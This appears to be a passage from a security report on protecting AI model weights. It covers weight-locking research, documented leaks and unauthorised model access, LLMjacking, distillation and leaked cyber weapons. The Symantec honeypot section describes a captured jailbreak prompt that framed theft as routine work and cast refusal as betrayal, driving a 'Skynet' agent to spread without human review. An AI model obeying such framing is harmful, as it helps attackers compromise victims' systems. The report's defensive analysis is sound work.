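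*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to publish a model's weights while reserving some abilities for people who hold a secret key. The key lists which parameters, about 5% of the total, to swap with one another. The published file works as an ordinary public model, and applying the swaps turns it into a second model with extra abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, because swapping the parameters of an already trained model would ruin it.

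In one experiment, researchers taught the locked arrangement of a small model 400 invented biographical facts. The model recalled all of them with the key and none without it. An attacker with 90% of the key still got almost nothing. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on half of the facts taught the model that half but revealed nothing about the rest.

Invented facts are unusually easy to protect, because nobody can learn them anywhere else. A thief who wanted real biology or hacking skills could try to train the public model on ordinary textbooks and code, without breaking the lock. The researchers did not test this approach. They also did not prove mathematically that the lock is secure, and they found that the locked parameters leave a partly visible trace in the weights.

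An intruder who stole the key could fully unlock the model. El Feghali and colleagues calculate that the key for a model with 200 billion parameters would take up about 539 kilobytes, so an egress limit would barely delay its theft. Any server that runs the unlocked model must also hold its parameters in the unlocked order, so an intruder who can read that server's memory doesn't need the key.

Another design removes a small set of especially important weights and uses them as the key. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, tested it on models that sort images into 100 categories, where guessing is right 1% of the time. The models were 1.02% accurate without the key and as accurate as unlocked models with it. Under earlier locks, a model could reach up to 87% accuracy without the key after its owner updated it, because the update overwrote the lock. The new design avoids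 this by confining every update to the weights in the key. Wang, Ma and colleagues assume that secure hardware protects the key and do not consider attacks on that hardware, such as those that have succeeded against Intel and AMD processors since late 2025.

### Models tied to approved hardware

A developer could also make a model work properly only on approved hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to do this. A *soft lock* trains a model to work well in the format that approved chips use and badly in formats that suit other chips. A *hard lock* scrambles the weights using a fingerprint of the approved hardware, such as tiny differences in its timing or memory.

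In one test of a soft lock, a small image model was right 93% of the time in the approved format and about 10% of the time in another, no better than guessing among ten categories. Retraining for about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy of some locked models, but other locks resisted retraining better. A thief could also avoid retraining by imitating the approved format in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the thief would need about twice as many chips to do the same work as fast.

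Hard locks vary more in how difficult they are to break. The timing fingerprint has at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities, which a computer can search. Some chip models also share a fingerprint, so a thief might only have to buy the right kind of chip. A fingerprint based on the memory of one particular chip is far harder to guess. Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks is secure on its own, and that they did not design them to stop someone with physical access to the approved hardware.

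For a developer worried about a breach, the main gap, as with secret keys, is that an intruder may already be inside the machine that decrypts the weights. A hard lock would help more if the thief took a stored backup, but ordinary encryption also protects a backup, as long as the key is kept elsewhere.

A form of encryption that lets a computer run a model without decrypting it would close this gap. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can run only models with tens of millions of parameters.

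### What the safeguards cost the user and the thief

The methods below are meant to make a stolen model harder to misuse, whereas forensic watermarks only help trace a leak. These methods involve very different trade-offs.

| Safeguard | Cost to the developer and legitimate users | What a thief needs to undo it | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Some refusals of legitimate requests | A few dozen examples, or an edit with no training | About 1 trillion parameters (Kimi K2.5) |
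| TAR | Exam score of 18% instead of about 45% in one test | A stronger attack than the training rehearsed | 8 billion |
| Data filtering | Under 1% extra computing, and a model that knows less biology | The missing documents, and enough expertise to choose and use them | 6.9 billion |
| Swapped parameters | About 5% more computing, slightly slower learning, and a key to guard | The key, or a server running the unlocked model | 0.65 billion |
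| Hardware soft lock | A short extra training run, and a restricted choice of chips | Training data, or about twice as many chips | Under 1 billion in accuracy tests |

Of the safeguards in the table, filtering the training data best balances protection against usefulness. It has little effect on users unless they work in the filtered subject, and a thief needs knowledge as well as computing power to restore what was left out. But the developer has to choose what to leave out before training begins, and cannot add the protection to an existing model. Filtering also has not been shown to work for hacking, which is probably what many thieves would want a stolen model for.

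For every method except refusal training, the largest uncertainty is how it would work on larger models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times as large as the models trained on filtered data and more than 4,000 times as large as the largest model with swapped parameters. A larger model might infer the filtered knowledge from harmless text or relearn it from fewer examples. It might also have more capacity to keep locked abilities separate from public ones. Developers could resolve part of this uncertainty by training a large model on filtered data and letting outsiders try to restore the missing knowledge.

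## Recorded cases of leaked weights and hijacked model access

At least three sets of model weights have leaked to the public since 2022, and each time strangers were running the model within days. Unauthorized use of models whose weights have not leaked is far more common. The best-documented case of such use involved a model that Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability.

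### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

NovelAI, a small American company, sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022, days after it launched the picture service, an intruder broke into the online repositories where the company kept its code. The intruder took software and image models, and a package of about 50 GB soon circulated on a file-sharing network. The models were modified versions of Stable Diffusion, a free image model, so people could run them on a gaming PC with programs they already had. Within days, the most popular of those programs supported features unique to NovelAI's version. Hobbyists also blended the stolen weights with other models, and many believe that Anything V3, a popular free anime model released that autumn, was derived from the stolen weights.

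The documented harm was commercial, since NovelAI lost exclusive control of a product it had just begun to sell. It could not get the files back, but it kept its subscription service running and released better image models in 2023.

The weights of Meta's LLaMA language models leaked without a break-in. Meta announced the models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

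On 10 March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop by compressing it to 4 bits per parameter. Hobbyists soon had it running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. On 13 March, Stanford researchers, who had the weights legitimately, announced that they had trained the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600. They published their 52,000 training examples, and others used them to do much the same in a few hours on one gaming graphics card. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse anything, so nobody had to remove refusals from it.

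Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but the notices could not remove the files from people's computers. In June 2023, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Their example did not show that a fraudster had used the model. In July, Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

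In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. He did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer. He suggested giving Mistral credit rather than demanding that the uploader take the model down. The files stored at most about 5 bits per parameter, but hobbyists converted them to the 16-bit format that fine-tuning software expects and blended the result with other models.

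Only NovelAI's leak required an intrusion. Meta and Mistral had each given model weights to outsiders and relied on them not to share them. A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers avoids that risk, so these two leaks are weak evidence of how easily someone could steal a closed model.

These cases also make running a stolen model look easier than it might be. NovelAI's intruder took the code along with the weights, Meta had published code for running LLaMA, and Mistral had built Miqu from Llama 2, which free programs already supported, so nobody had to work out an unknown design. All three models were also small enough, at least after compression, for a well-equipped hobbyist to run at home, unlike a file of several terabytes.

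### Thefts that nobody announces

By early December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed that anyone had stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that no one has. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because the leakers put the files online. A foreign intelligence agency would keep its copy secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might also have reasons not to disclose it. A list of known leaks therefore includes nearly every case in which someone wanted to make a model public, but it may not include any thefts by states for their own use.

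The lack of documented harm from the three leaks is also hard to interpret. When criminals use a hosted model, its developer has records of their requests and can publish what it finds. Nobody keeps such records for a leaked copy running on someone else's computer, and a fraudulent email doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Published cases of misuse would therefore come mostly from hosted models even if criminals used leaked ones just as often.

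The record is some evidence that no one used LLaMA to cause a spectacular disaster. If someone had, investigators would probably have seized a computer and found the model on it. But LLaMA was a weak model by the standards of 2026, and people could replace it with a better free one after five months. Its apparently harmless history is a poor guide to what would happen if someone stole a model that can break into well-defended networks.

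### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had working attacks by morning. Anthropic therefore restricted the model to a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, with a dozen named partners and about 40 other organisations.

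A handful of people in a private online forum were using the model the same day, and they kept using it regularly until Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The story relied on documents and one anonymous source, who supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, which quotes Bloomberg's story at length, explains how a group gained access to the model. Its members met on Discord to hunt for information about unreleased models. One of them had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps developers train AI, had exposed the format of the online addresses Anthropic used for earlier models, and the group used it to guess Mythos's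 address. Bloomberg's source said that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

The source said members had Mythos build simple websites and avoided anything related to hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. Anthropic told reporters it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no sign that the activity had gone further.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. Lindner thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. The ease of the break-in makes Chinese access plausible, but Lindner offered no evidence of it. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious activity on Mythos in the hacking cases it investigated from December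 2025 to August 2026, though such a review can cover only misuse the company detected.

### The account in Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic published a fuller account in a 186-page risk report on 14 August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the disclosure. After an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April, the company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program access a model. The contractors worked at data-labelling vendors, which supply people to write and rate training examples. They used the key on models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. A security blog's reading of the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the flaw was in a data-collection platform, and that the contractors reached the models through the vendor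 environment instead of the service Anthropic sells to customers.

The press and company accounts differ on several points:

| | Press and state bulletin, April 2026 | Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A handful of forum members, one of them a contractor who evaluated models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| Way in | The contractor's own access, plus a guess at the model's address | An API key obtained through a flaw in a platform |
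| Duration | 7 April to at least 21 April | About two weeks for Mythos Preview; several weeks for the access path |
| Other models | Other unreleased models | Models outside the contractors' assigned work |
| End | Revoked by 28 April | Contained within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning of it |

These are probably two descriptions of the same incident. Both involve contractors, a vendor's systems, a method of access that also reached other models, and about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's story also ran two weeks after the launch, and a reporter's request for comment could have been the outside tip. The two methods of access are compatible, since someone with a key still has to specify which model to use, and the group might have guessed that.

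A bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), supports this reading. On 28 April it relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access and had no other concerns about access control. If there had been two separate incidents that month, Anthropic must either have discovered the second after making that statement or left it out of what it told the state.

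The accounts still conflict on whether the contractor's access was legitimate. Bloomberg's source said it was, while Anthropic wrote that contractors had exploited a flaw. Both had an interest in their own version, since the source feared reprisals and would look better if the group had only looked around with a valid login, while Anthropic would look better if someone had broken a rule to get in. The number of people is also unclear. The bulletin, citing public reports, put it at three.

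The bulletin also gives 14 April as the release date, which would shorten the exposure to a week, but The Next Web's date of 7 April fits the two weeks Anthropic gave. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. If the accounts describe one incident, his report was probably out of date, since Anthropic knew about the claim by 21 April and contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

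Anthropic could end the misuse in an afternoon, which Meta could never do with LLaMA, but Anthropic first had to learn of the misuse from an outsider. A spy who told nobody might have kept the access longer, and even two weeks could be enough to find flaws in a few chosen targets' software.

The intruders also got a less protected version than customers would have had, because the vendor platforms did not run the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Thezvi agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried more that someone had used the access for distillation. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had concluded that nobody had taken weights or reached customer data.

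### The trade in stolen access

Most hijackers want to use ordinary paid models without paying. The security company Sysdig named the practice *LLMjacking* in May 2024, after finding people using stolen cloud-computing passwords to run AI models at the victims' expense. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Sysdig's Crystal Morin said that thieves who had wanted free answers for themselves later moved on to underground marketplaces, and that by June 2026 one was using somebody else's model to run an automated hacking tool. Sysdig saw the thief testing the tool but not using it on anyone else.

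LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reported that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had found sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at discounts of up to 97%, which would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer bans the account. Bans then become a routine expense for the seller and interrupt the buyer's access only briefly, so they are less effective than they seem. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that such attacks had grown significantly in 2026.

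Thieves also target servers that companies have left open by mistake. Early in 2026, the security company SentinelLabs and the internet-mapping company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for running AI models. About half could take actions as well as write text. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) explains that Ollama requires no password by default. It also describes an underground seller known as "Hecker", who offered discounted access to more than 30 AI providers and took payment in cryptocurrency or through PayPal.

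An open Ollama server usually runs an open-weight model that anyone can download for free, so a hijacker gains computing power and anonymity but no new abilities. Someone who takes over a *gateway*, a server that passes requests to a company's paid accounts, can also use a leading closed model. The security company Zenity detected three operators who seized servers of both kinds between March and May 2026. One loaded an attack program and pointed it at a working French auction site. Infobae does not report whether the attack succeeded.

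Hultquist described criminals and state-linked groups that broke into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. One was a Chinese espionage group that had previously attacked the United States. None of these groups is known to have run stolen weights, but a thief who had some could use the same method to run them without buying chips or renting them under a false name. However, few victims own enough linked chips to run a leading model, and those that do would probably notice that the chips were busy.

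Heavy use of stolen keys also risks detection. Morin pointed out that a hijacker who uses a model lightly may go unnoticed, while one who uses two billion tokens a day will probably cause a visible spike. A thief might avoid this by spreading the work across many victims, but that requires a steady supply of new keys.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reports that attackers have used a stolen customer account or key against that customer's own systems, staff or clients. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests over time, because no single request looked harmful.

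### Symantec's decoy server

Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a *honeypot*, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable system and records what intruders do, to see who was looking for open AI services. It posed as an AI service without a password. By the time Symantec published its findings on 21 October 2026, the decoy had received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen keys or probes for exposed settings files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. The average of only a few requests per address suggests automatic scanning more than sustained attacks.

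In the summer of 2026, an attacker who mistook the decoy for a real model sent it the complete instructions for a hacking agent. The instructions included about 74 tools for finding targets, exploiting known flaws, copying databases, stealing passwords and controlling hijacked computers. In a setting its makers called "Skynet", the agent was supposed to keep finding and infecting new machines for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. It was also supposed to install software that mines cryptocurrency for the attacker.

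The instructions were designed to keep the model from refusing. They presented password theft as normal programming work, cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal, and banned words such as "illegal" from its answers. A hijacker who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers cannot retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards, so has to get around them with prompts.

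The next day, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a hidden command. The command was a script for installing mining software, apparently written for security camera servers. The two requests may have come from the same people, but the timing alone does not prove it.

The decoy shows what the attackers intended, but not whether the agent worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the decoy never ran the tools it received. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reported that the criminals had stolen passwords and other data, but also noted that Symantec had not said how many victims, if any, the agent had compromised. Evidence from a decoy cannot support the claim that the theft succeeded.

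Other decoys have recorded similar interest. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* (2026) reported that decoys run by the security company GreyNoise captured more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes another operation that fed a marketplace called silver.inc. By the end of that January, most of the recorded traffic came from a different attacker, who was looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases, mainly as a way into the company. None of these figures count successful hijackings, because an attacker may send thousands of requests without gaining access or may need only one working key.

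### Distillation compared with theft

The largest recorded effort to extract value from closed models has relied on distillation, without stolen weights and mostly without stolen accounts. In a joint advisory issued on 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists the companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Defense One (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, and that some requests went through resellers whose systems automatically disguise the customer.

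The three companies Anthropic had already accused in February were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that their 16 million exchanges came from over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks. Anthropic wrote that the volume and narrow focus of the prompts had revealed the campaigns, and that it had traced some accounts to individual researchers. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes good training material for another model.

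These figures come from companies accusing their competitors and from a government accusing a rival state. Anthropic can count the traffic through its own accounts, so its traffic totals are probably accurate. It is harder to establish how much that traffic improved the Chinese models. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", but that cannot be proved from the number of tokens taken.

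Distillation has several advantages over theft for a company that wants to sell AI. It produces a model of the company's own design, sized for its chips, which the company can offer openly without running a stolen file that a watermark or secret phrase might expose. The company can also repeat the process whenever a better model comes out, without finding a new way into the developer's servers. An egress limit doesn't hinder distillation either, because the data leaves as ordinary answers to customers. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens at four bytes each, all 16 million exchanges would come to 64 GB.

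Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that the developer's filters keep from customers, and possibly a model that the developer has not released. A distiller, who trains another model on the original's answers, gets only an imitation of what the original shows. The developer can also make those answers less useful for training. Anthropic has a small model paraphrase some of the text that its Fable 5 model writes between actions, and shows summaries instead of the model's full reasoning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that these measures clearly reduced what a copier gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology, but that Anthropic does not yet consider them highly robust against deliberate circumvention.

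Better defences against distillation could make stealing model weights more attractive, a risk Anthropic identifies. A company that can collect good training data through fake accounts has little reason to attempt a difficult break-in. If developers check customers more strictly and disguise more of what their models write, the weights become relatively more valuable to anyone able to steal them.

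## Recorded cases of stolen software tools used against others

The public record contains little about attacks on others using software stolen from an AI developer. It contains much more about cyber weapons, the programs that governments and their contractors write to break into computers. Thieves have taken several sets of these, and investigators can often recognise a stolen program from the code attackers leave on victims' machines. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, but it is still useful because the owner of a cyber weapon, like the owner of a model, cannot take back a stolen copy.

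### The NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published

Many cyber weapons rely on an *exploit*, code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its maker never intended, such as giving a stranger control of the computer. The most valuable exploits use *zero-days*, flaws that the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic espionage, kept a stock of these exploits.

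In August 2016, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of tools from the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a team of hackers believed to be part of the NSA. The Shadow Brokers published samples over the following months. According to CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team for EU institutions, they released a bundle of the tools on 14 April 2017. Its best-known exploit, EternalBlue, could take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything. The bundle also contained DoublePulsar, a *backdoor* that lets an intruder back into a computer, and FuzzBunch, a program for operating the other tools.

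A month earlier, on 14 March, Microsoft had released an update that fixed the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. The NSA had reportedly warned the company after learning of the theft. But many organisations had not installed the update.

On 12 May, 28 days after the bundle appeared, a program called WannaCry began encrypting people's files and demanding payment. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers without human help, and within days had reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The United States later blamed North Korea.

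NotPetya followed on 27 June. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, first hid it in an update for Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread using EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance. It also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others, including some that had Microsoft's fix for the exploits, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company.

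Estimates of the damage from attacks with the stolen tools vary. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts it in the billions of dollars for each attack, but Itkin and Cohen's *The Story of Jian* (2021) puts WannaCry's at hundreds of millions. A press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) gives a total of more than $10 billion for North Korean and Russian attacks with the tools.

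### Chinese groups that had the tools earlier

At least two Chinese espionage groups had used versions of NSA tools before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes how one of them, Buckeye, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and a Belgian educational institution an hour later. Buckeye used a variant of the NSA's DoublePulsar, but had built its own exploit tool to install it. The tool combined two flaws, one that two NSA exploits also used and a zero-day that Buckeye had apparently found itself. By September 2016, Buckeye had extended the tool to 64-bit versions of Windows.

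Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few of the NSA's tools. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt them from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack. If so, Buckeye would not have needed to break into the NSA to get them.

Itkin and Cohen, who work for the security company Check Point, found strong evidence that another group, APT31, had the NSA's own files for an exploit called EpMe. EpMe lets an intruder who is already inside a Windows computer take full control of it. APT31 compiled its own version in October 2014 and was using it by 2015. This copy gathered many details about the victim's version of Windows but used only three, and this unusual code helped the researchers match it to the NSA's files. The defence company Lockheed Martin caught the copy in use and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017.

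During those years, no fix existed because Microsoft didn't know about the flaw. But the known attacks were few and probably aimed at stealing information, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya spread indiscriminately, months after a fix was available. A thief who keeps a tool secret can use it for longer, but has reason to use it sparingly to avoid exposing it. Publishing a tool shortens its useful life but gives it to many people who have no reason to be careful with it.

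### FireEye's early warning

On 8 December 2020, the American security company FireEye (2020) announced that hackers working for a state had stolen the tools of its *red team*, the staff who imitate real attackers to test customers' defences. FireEye did not know whether the hackers meant to use the tools or publish them. With the announcement, it released hundreds of rules that antivirus and network-monitoring programs could use to detect the tools, and a list of the known flaws that organisations needed to fix.

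FireEye said it had seen nobody using the stolen tools. CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert issued the same day, mentions no reports of misuse. Both statements came too early to show whether the response worked, and the tools may have been of little use to a capable state. None of the tools used a zero-day, and FireEye had already made many of them public. According to the report quoted by Schneier on Security, the NSA's purpose-built weapons were more useful than FireEye's tools, which were essentially based on malware the company had seen in attacks by others.

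A thief can also evade detection rules by rewriting a tool until the rules no longer match it. Fixing the flaw the tool exploits gives more lasting protection, because rewriting the exploit won't reopen the flaw.

### Exploits sold by a Trenchant executive

Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant, stole eight exploit components over about three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. Trenchant is part of the American defence contractor L3Harris and develops exploits for the United States and its allies. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, his contracts with the broker also included regular payments for "follow-on support". The broker could therefore get help from someone who knew the tools, which a hacker who had only copied the files would not have.

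La Nouvelle Tribune's *USA* (2026) reports that the authorities alerted Trenchant to a leak in October 2024, and that the company put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He kept selling until July 2025, pleaded guilty that October, and was sentenced in February 2026.

The US Treasury has since identified the broker as Operation Zero and accused it of reselling the tools to "at least one unauthorized user" (Nextgov, *Treasury sanctions Russian firm*, 2026). Officials have not publicly tied any particular attack to the tools. The $35 million loss that Williams admitted to was his employer's. A prosecutor's statement that the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices describes their capability rather than any actual use.

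Coruna, a set of 23 iPhone exploits, might be linked to later attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced its use by three users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had put it on hacked Ukrainian websites, and by the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on a large network of fake financial sites.

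Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that it is still unclear how the kit leaked. The Justice Department did not say which exploits Williams sold, as Lawfare pointed out, so he may have had nothing to do with Coruna. Google's researchers suspected an active second-hand market in exploits, through which the kit could have passed from one user to the next regardless of who first leaked it.

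Coruna's makers had made the kit easy to reuse, with detailed comments in fluent English and parts that fitted together well. The criminals kept the exploits and used them to install software that stole cryptocurrency. In one place they deployed a debugging version by mistake, which exposed the kit's internal code names. The mistake suggests that using the kit took much less skill than building it.

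Coruna worked only on iPhones running software from December 2023 or earlier. In January 2024, almost two years before the criminals' campaign, Apple fixed the newest web browser flaw that the kit used to break in. The criminals could still profit from the kit because some people had not updated their phones.

### What decided the harm

| Stolen tools | Work needed before reuse | Could victims install a fix? | Owner's warning | Recorded harm |
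|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA tools, after publication | Little to run them; more to build a worm | Yes, for a month before publication | Reportedly a private one to Microsoft | More than $10 billion |
| NSA tools, used earlier by Chinese groups | Skilled rebuilding and adaptation | Not until March 2017 at the earliest | None known | Espionage of unknown extent |
| FireEye's testing tools | Little | Yes | Public, with detection rules | None known when FireEye announced the theft |
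| Coruna | Little, apart from adding new software to install | Yes, for the criminals' campaign | None known | Spying and theft of cryptocurrency |

The table leaves out Williams's eight components because too little is public about what they did.

The most costly attacks relied on tools that were ready to run. North Korea and Russia already had skilled hackers, who still had to write WannaCry and NotPetya, but because of the leak they didn't have to find a flaw in Windows and develop a reliable exploit for it. FuzzBunch made the NSA's tools even easier to operate. Buckeye didn't have FuzzBunch, so it had to build more of its attack itself.

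A fix helps only if people install it. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released its update and NotPetya 105 days after, and both still had many victims. The harm might have been far worse without the update, since every computer with the flaw would have been exposed to EternalBlue. A warning from a stolen tool's owner therefore helps most when it reaches the company that can fix the flaw early enough for customers to install the update before an attack.

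Quick disclosure depends on the owner knowing about the theft. FireEye discovered the intrusion itself and could describe exactly what it had lost. Trenchant learned of a leak from outsiders and then put the person who had stolen the tools in charge of the investigation.

### Claude Code's exposed source

The best-known recent leak of an AI developer's software was accidental. On 31 March 2026, the researcher Chaofan Shou found the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a package the company had published for users to install. The code contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines (The Hacker News, 2026). Companies usually scramble such code before publishing it, but Anthropic had included a file that made it readable again. The company called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". According to NDTV's *Anthropic's AI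 Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code*, it was the second such leak in a year.

People copied the code within hours. Anthropic withdrew the package and sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies, but Zscaler still found the code in hundreds of public collections.

The best-documented harm came from criminals who used news of the leak as bait. TrendAI found that within a day they were offering fake copies of the leaked code that installed a password stealer and software for routing other people's traffic through the victim's computer. They didn't need any of Anthropic's code to do this, and they would probably have used other bait without the leak, because they had been impersonating more than 25 software brands since February.

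The leak could also help attackers find flaws in Claude Code. Within days, the security company Adversa AI reported a critical one, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. Notebookcheck explains that it affected the rules that let users forbid certain commands. The timing does not prove that the leak led to the discovery, although readable code is easier to search for mistakes. Anthropic can fix flaws like this with an update, as Microsoft did.

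The leak exposed a scaffold for models on Anthropic's servers but no model weights, so the company could still control access to the models. Users already had a working version of the scaffold. The leak gave competitors a detailed look at how Anthropic had built it, which they could use to improve their own agents, though nobody has shown how much they gained.

### What an attack scaffold adds

An attacker would gain more from a scaffold designed to break into computers. AI developers build such scaffolds to test how well their models can hack. ARTEX, a free scaffold of this kind published in July 2026, gives some idea of what a stolen one could do. It breaks an attack into tasks and assigns them to several AI agents. The user has to supply the model.

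The FBI warned in November that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions, thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI thought ARTEX let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. Most users connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and had no noticeable safeguards when the user presented an attack as a security test.

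The author withdrew ARTEX in October, but other people kept sharing copies and modified versions. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that Check Point's researchers found 2,557 systems that had hosted its control panel. Some of these installations may have belonged to legitimate testers, and the count doesn't show how many attacks took place.

Established criminals seem less interested. In *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools*, BushidoToken (2026) found smaller extortion groups trying such programs but no sign that leading ransomware gangs such as Akira and Qilin were using them. Those gangs already have skilled members and methods that work, so they may have less to gain. Like Coruna, a good attack scaffold may mainly help people who could not have built one.

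Like stolen weights, a stolen scaffold is valuable only to the extent that it works better than free alternatives such as ARTEX. It might work much better if the developer had spent years tuning it for a particular model, but much of that tuning might not help with a different model.

Some criminals publish their own tools so that others will use them. In May 2026, someone published the source code of Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that the criminal group TeamPCP had been using. TeamPCP then offered $1,000 to whoever could use it to compromise the most widely downloaded software. KrebsOnSecurity's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) quotes a security company's view that the group's real aim was to find recruits and buy stolen access.

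TeamPCP had also tampered with LiteLLM, a free gateway that connects users to more than 100 language models, and collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. An attacker may therefore gain more by tampering with software that AI companies and their customers trust than by stealing a copy of it.

### Training code and models kept for testing

Stolen training code is much less dangerous in the short term than a stolen scaffold, because the thief has to train a model before anyone else's computer is exposed. The developer therefore has more time to respond but can do little beyond warning the authorities, because no company can issue an update that stops a good training method from working.

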